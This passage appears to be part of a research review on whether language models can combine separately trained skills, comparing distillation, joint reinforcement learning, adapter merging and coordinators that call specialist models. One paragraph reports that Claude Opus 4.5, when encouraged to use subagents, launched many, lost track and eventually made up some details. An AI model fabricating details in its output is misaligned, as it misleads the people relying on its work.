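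Joint reinforcement learning also fell short on composed tasks, finishing 26.10% below the best teachers on average, compared with 23.82% for distillation. The failure to combine skills is therefore not unique to separate training. Wang and colleagues chose joint recipes that matched the distilled students on the components, but they did not tune the balance between skills for either method, so both might improve with tuning.

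The teachers also differed from those in the large developers' pipelines, which were specialists copied from the student. These teachers were general models with 30 to 32 billion parameters from outside the student's training, and they may already have been able to combine the skills. The coding teacher, for instance, scored 50% on questions about long code, higher than the student that had learned from both teachers. Part of the student's gap to the best teacher may therefore come from its smaller size. The student did better than the original model on two of the four composed tests, the same on one and slightly worse on the other.

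Some of the differences are also small. The long-code test has only 50 questions, according to *Gated Differentiable Working Memory for Long-Context Language Modeling* (2026), so the student answered 22 correctly, the joint model 23 and the best teacher 29. Students that had learned only coding or only long context answered 21 and 20. In the agent test, the student fixed about 40 of 500 bugs and its teacher about 49. The results are good evidence that large gains on individual skills needn't produce large gains on tasks that combine them, but not enough to rank distillation against joint training with much confidence.

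### Losses on harder problems

The same study found that training can make a model worse at harder problems within a single skill. This time the teachers included true specialists, copies of Qwen3-8B that were each trained by reinforcement learning on a different set of mathematics problems. The table shows how far each kind of model scored below the original on three difficult mathematics competitions.

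| Model | Average loss, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Specialists | 11.4 |
| Students of one specialist | 8.6 |
| Students of two or three specialists | 11.2 |
| Joint reinforcement learning on the same mixtures | 15.7 |
| Students of a 32-billion-parameter general model | 3.0 |

Joint reinforcement learning caused more forgetting than distillation from several specialists, possibly because distillation changed the parameters less. With a single teacher, the overall change was 55% as large as in reinforcement learning, but the study doesn't establish that the smaller change reduced forgetting.

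The choice of benchmarks somewhat exaggerates the losses. Wang and colleagues counted a benchmark as outside the training range if any of the three specialists scored 97% or less of the original model's score, so the specialists' results were bound to include some loss. This doesn't explain why joint training led to larger losses. A separate experiment with a 100-million-parameter model avoided this bias by measuring difficulty as the number of operations in a problem. The student gained 93–96% as much as its teacher on problems of 11 to 14 operations, which both had trained on, but only 76–86% as much on problems of 15 to 17.

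A stronger teacher and broader data together removed the loss. The 32-billion-parameter teacher was better than the student at the competition problems, but its students still lost 3 points when they practiced only on narrow sets of problems. When Wang and colleagues replaced a tenth of one student's grade-school problems with problems from a broader collection, it beat the original model on all five mathematics benchmarks. It scored 100% on one of the three competitions, where its teacher scored 95%. It matched its teacher on the other two, where a problem counted as solved if any of eight attempts was right, a more lenient measure than the average used in the table. They tried this remedy only on mathematics, so it is unknown whether it would help with composed tasks.

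### An arithmetic test that joint training won

Wang and colleagues also built a small test in which they knew the model could learn the combination. Each skill was to compute *ax* + *b* and keep only the remainder after dividing by a fixed number. Suppose A is 3*x* + 1, B is 2*x* + 5, and the fixed number is 7. Starting from 4, A gives 6 and B then gives 3. In the other order, B gives 6 and A then gives 5.

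A three-layer network first learned other operations of this kind. It then trained on A and B, each applied once and twice, and on a few examples that combined A or B with an operation it had already learned. No training example combined A with B. The table shows the average accuracy over five runs.

| Training | A and B combined, in the two orders |
|---|---|
| Specialist in A or B alone | 1–2% |
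| Student distilled from both specialists | 78% and 74% |
| Joint reinforcement learning | 93% and 90% |
| Direct training on the combination | 100% and 100% |

Neither specialist could do the combined task, but the student distilled from both usually could, so separately learned skills can combine when one model learns them all. Joint training still worked better. Wang and colleagues suggest this is because reinforcement learning checks whether an answer is right, while distillation copies a teacher that may be wrong. That advantage should matter most when the model can learn the skills well from such checks, as it could here.

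### Practice at combining

*Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that training one model on all the components isn't enough either. The tasks involved standard ways of storing data, such as lists and search trees. For example, a model might be given the list [1, 2, 3] and have to insert 4 at position 2, delete the item at position 0 and insert 5 at position 1 (counting from 0). The list should become [1, 2, 4, 3], then [2, 4, 3], then [2, 5, 4, 3].

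He et al. trained one copy of a 4-billion-parameter model on single operations and another on sequences of them. The first copy got better at single insertions and deletions but improved little or not at all at sequences that mixed them. The second got better at sequences and was about as good as the first at single operations. Two other models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, showed the same asymmetry. The gap was largest in a task with several branches, where the model had to work out intermediate results separately and then combine them. Almost every model could do the individual steps, but the score of the one trained only on steps soon fell to nearly zero as the full task got longer.

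One reason is that errors accumulate over a long chain of steps. Another is that sequences produce intermediate states that may never appear in training on single operations. The comparison somewhat favors training on sequences, because both copies had the same number of training steps and each sequence gave practice in several operations. But this extra practice can't easily explain the result on the branching task, where the individual steps were already easy.

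In other experiments, models also needed some practice at combining skills, but the results conflict on how much. In *Select and Improve* (2026), reinforcement learning on chains of three to five algebra problems worked well if the model had already seen two-part examples. If it had seen none, it didn't improve, even though it could solve the individual problems. The paper notes that this conflicts with earlier work in which reinforcement learning taught a model to combine skills it already had. *Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite* (2025) supports the earlier result. A small model that learned the separate skills and then had reinforcement learning on composed tasks solved 36.9% of problems in the hardest test of generalization, compared with 10.5% for ordinary fine-tuning on composed examples.

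Even the more optimistic result came from training on composed tasks. This training also helps with combinations the model hasn't seen, which matters when there are thousands of them. *Composition-RL* (2026) trained models on pairs of problems in which the second required the answer to the first. On problems with three parts, this raised an 8-billion-parameter model's accuracy to 73.7%, compared with 46.4% after ordinary reinforcement learning. The gains over ordinary reinforcement learning were smaller for a 14-billion-parameter model (70.1% to 80.4%) and a 30-billion-parameter model (58.5% to 78.4%).

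*From Reasoning Traces to Reusable Modules* (2026) reports a similar result for chains of functions. Reinforcement learning on three-function chains raised accuracy on unseen chains of two to eight functions by an average of 40.3% over fine-tuning alone. Reinforcement learning on single functions reached only 14.8% accuracy on new chains. Performance also depends on how the skills are combined. In *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, Park, Kaur and Arora (2025) studied a game in which the model must use arithmetic to reach a target number. Their model learned to use unfamiliar arrangements of operations but remained unreliable on some deeply nested ones.

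The practice at combining can even come from within a single field. In *A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (2025), a model learned from the writings of many simulated experts, each of whom knew only one group of facts. The model could then answer questions that linked facts from two experts, which neither expert could have answered. Its accuracy on these questions rose steadily with the number of examples it had seen linking two facts within one expert's field. A developer may therefore not need training examples for every pair of fields, as long as the model often has to combine what it learns within each field.

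### Combining separately trained adapters

The same principle helps when specialists are actually trained separately. *Pause Recycling LoRAs and Prioritize Mechanisms* (Chen, Hoang and colleagues, 2025) tested LoRA adapters, which are small sets of parameters added to a shared model. One adapter learned who was married to whom, and another learned where people lived. The combined system then had to identify where a given person's spouse lived. The facts were invented, so the original models couldn't have learned the answers already.

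The table shows accuracy for two models, with 3 billion and 14 billion parameters. The worked examples used made-up names and included written reasoning for both steps.

| What the adapters learned besides their own facts | 3 billion | 14 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.0% | 7.8% |
| Worked examples of the combination, in both adapters | 73.5% | 94.1% |
| The same examples with only the final answer | 1.0% | 3.9% |
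| Worked examples in the marriage adapter only | 9.8% | 11.8% |
| Worked examples in the residence adapter only | 10.8% | 27.5% |
| Worked examples combining each adapter's relation with a different one | 43.1% | 92.2% |

Adapters that had not been trained to combine their skills were almost useless together. Chen and colleagues prove for a simple one-layer network that adding two such adapters blends their answers instead of feeding one into the other. The results were better in the last row, where the marriage adapter was trained on questions such as where someone's spouse studied, and the residence adapter on questions about where someone's relative lived. Neither was trained on the combination in the test, yet the larger model did almost as well as when both were. Separately trained adapters can evidently work together if each learns a common way of reasoning in steps, but developers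 have to plan for this before training them.

Results on mathematics are mixed. *LoRA Soups* (2024) found that combining a mathematics adapter with a coding adapter worked better than training on both kinds of data together. Chen and colleagues object that the test problems were mostly familiar ones with different numbers. They combined adapters trained on two easier versions of a set of word problems and tested them on a harder version. Accuracy rose from 5% to at most 10% for a small general model, but fell from 68% to at most 34% for a model that was already good at mathematics. The drop may be due more to poorly chosen training data than to combining skills, because the adapters had learned from solutions in plain language, while the original model normally solved problems with code.

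Merging whole models may work better for some pairs of skills. *Model Merging* (2026) reports that merging a coding model with a Japanese-language model can produce one that handles coding requests in Japanese. These skills may be easy to combine, since the language of a request has little effect on the program needed. On AppWorld, a benchmark of tasks in simulated everyday apps, *When Model Merging Rivals Joint Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found no significant difference between two merged specialists and a jointly trained model. However, all the trained models solved between 12% and 16% of the tasks, so the test could have missed a real difference.

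### Calling two specialists in turn

A coordinator might avoid the problem by leaving the skills in separate models. *Putting It All into Context* (Jiang, Ruan et al., 2025) tested this on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software bugs. Gemini 1.5 Pro could read up to 2 million tokens, enough for most of the programs once comments and tests were removed, but it was a weaker coder than Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Gemini therefore read the program and chose six relevant files, and Claude tried to fix the bug using those files.

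| System | Bugs fixed |
|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro alone | 38.0% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro choosing files, Claude 3.7 Sonnet fixing them | 48.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro alone | 50.8% |

The pair fixed 53 more bugs than the first Gemini model alone, so two models called in turn can do much of what a single model with both skills can do. A newer single model did slightly better than the pair, but the pair would still have been very useful to a developer who needed the system before the newer model existed. Both models in the pair were large general models, not narrow specialists.

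The method works because the first model only needs to name the right files, which the second model can then read directly. Passing on a shortened version would be riskier. *Skip the Compressor* (2026) explains that many editing tools find the place to change by matching the exact text. When a program shortened the files to save space, a coding model tried to rewrite a line that didn't exist in the original.

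Bug fixing may also need less long-context ability than it seems to. Raju, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *The Limits of Long-Context Reasoning in Automated Bug Fixing*, found that agents usually stayed below 20,000 to 30,000 tokens because they looked at a program a little at a time. GPT-5-nano fixed 31 of 100 bugs this way, but none when given a single 64,000-token prompt containing every file it needed. Length doesn't explain the whole difference, because many of the failed attempts had formatting errors, such as wrong line numbers, that an agent can notice and correct. Still, an agent that can search doesn't need to have the whole program in its context, so it may not need a long-context specialist.

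Questions about how a whole program works are harder to divide. Wang and colleagues took their long-code questions from *LongBench v2* (2024), and answering them requires reasoning across several files. Zhang, Kraska and Khattab used the same type of question in *Recursive Language Models* (2025) to test a coordinator that keeps the text outside its own context. The coordinator writes code to search the text and can also send passages to helper models.

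| Coordinator | Model alone | Search with code, no helpers | Search with code and helpers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 24% | 58% | 62% |
| Qwen3-Coder | 20% | 66% | 56% |

Some of the programs were too long for either model to read alone, which partly explains the low scores in the first column. Most of the improvement came from searching with code. With helpers, GPT-5 gave two more correct answers out of 50, while Qwen3-Coder gave five fewer. Zhang and colleagues attribute Qwen3-Coder's decline to frequent coding errors, which spread when it delegated more. Helpers were much more useful when the answer depended on almost every pair of entries in a long list. On that task, GPT-5 scored 0.1% alone, 43.9% with code, and 76.0% when its helpers could call helpers of their own.

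Delegation can also make a model perform worse. In *LOCA-bench* (2026), Claude Opus 4.5 scored lower with a framework that encouraged it to use subagents than without one. It launched many subagents before it understood the task and filled its context with irrelevant material. It then had to start again by itself, and eventually made up some details.

A coordinator's performance depends partly on whether it can work out how to divide the problem. Zhang and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 problems made of smaller ones that depended on each other. Letting it write code and call helpers raised its overall score from 38.7% to 50.6% but lowered its mathematics score from 26.0% to 5.6%. With hints about how to divide the problems, it scored 32.0% in mathematics and 65.6% overall.

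Training can teach some of this ability. Qwen3-8B initially coordinated poorly, partly because it couldn't code well enough. Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned it on 1,000 examples of a larger model coordinating tasks unrelated to their four main tests, and its scores on those tests rose by a median of 28%. The helpers needed no extra training, because each received an ordinary question about a short piece of text.
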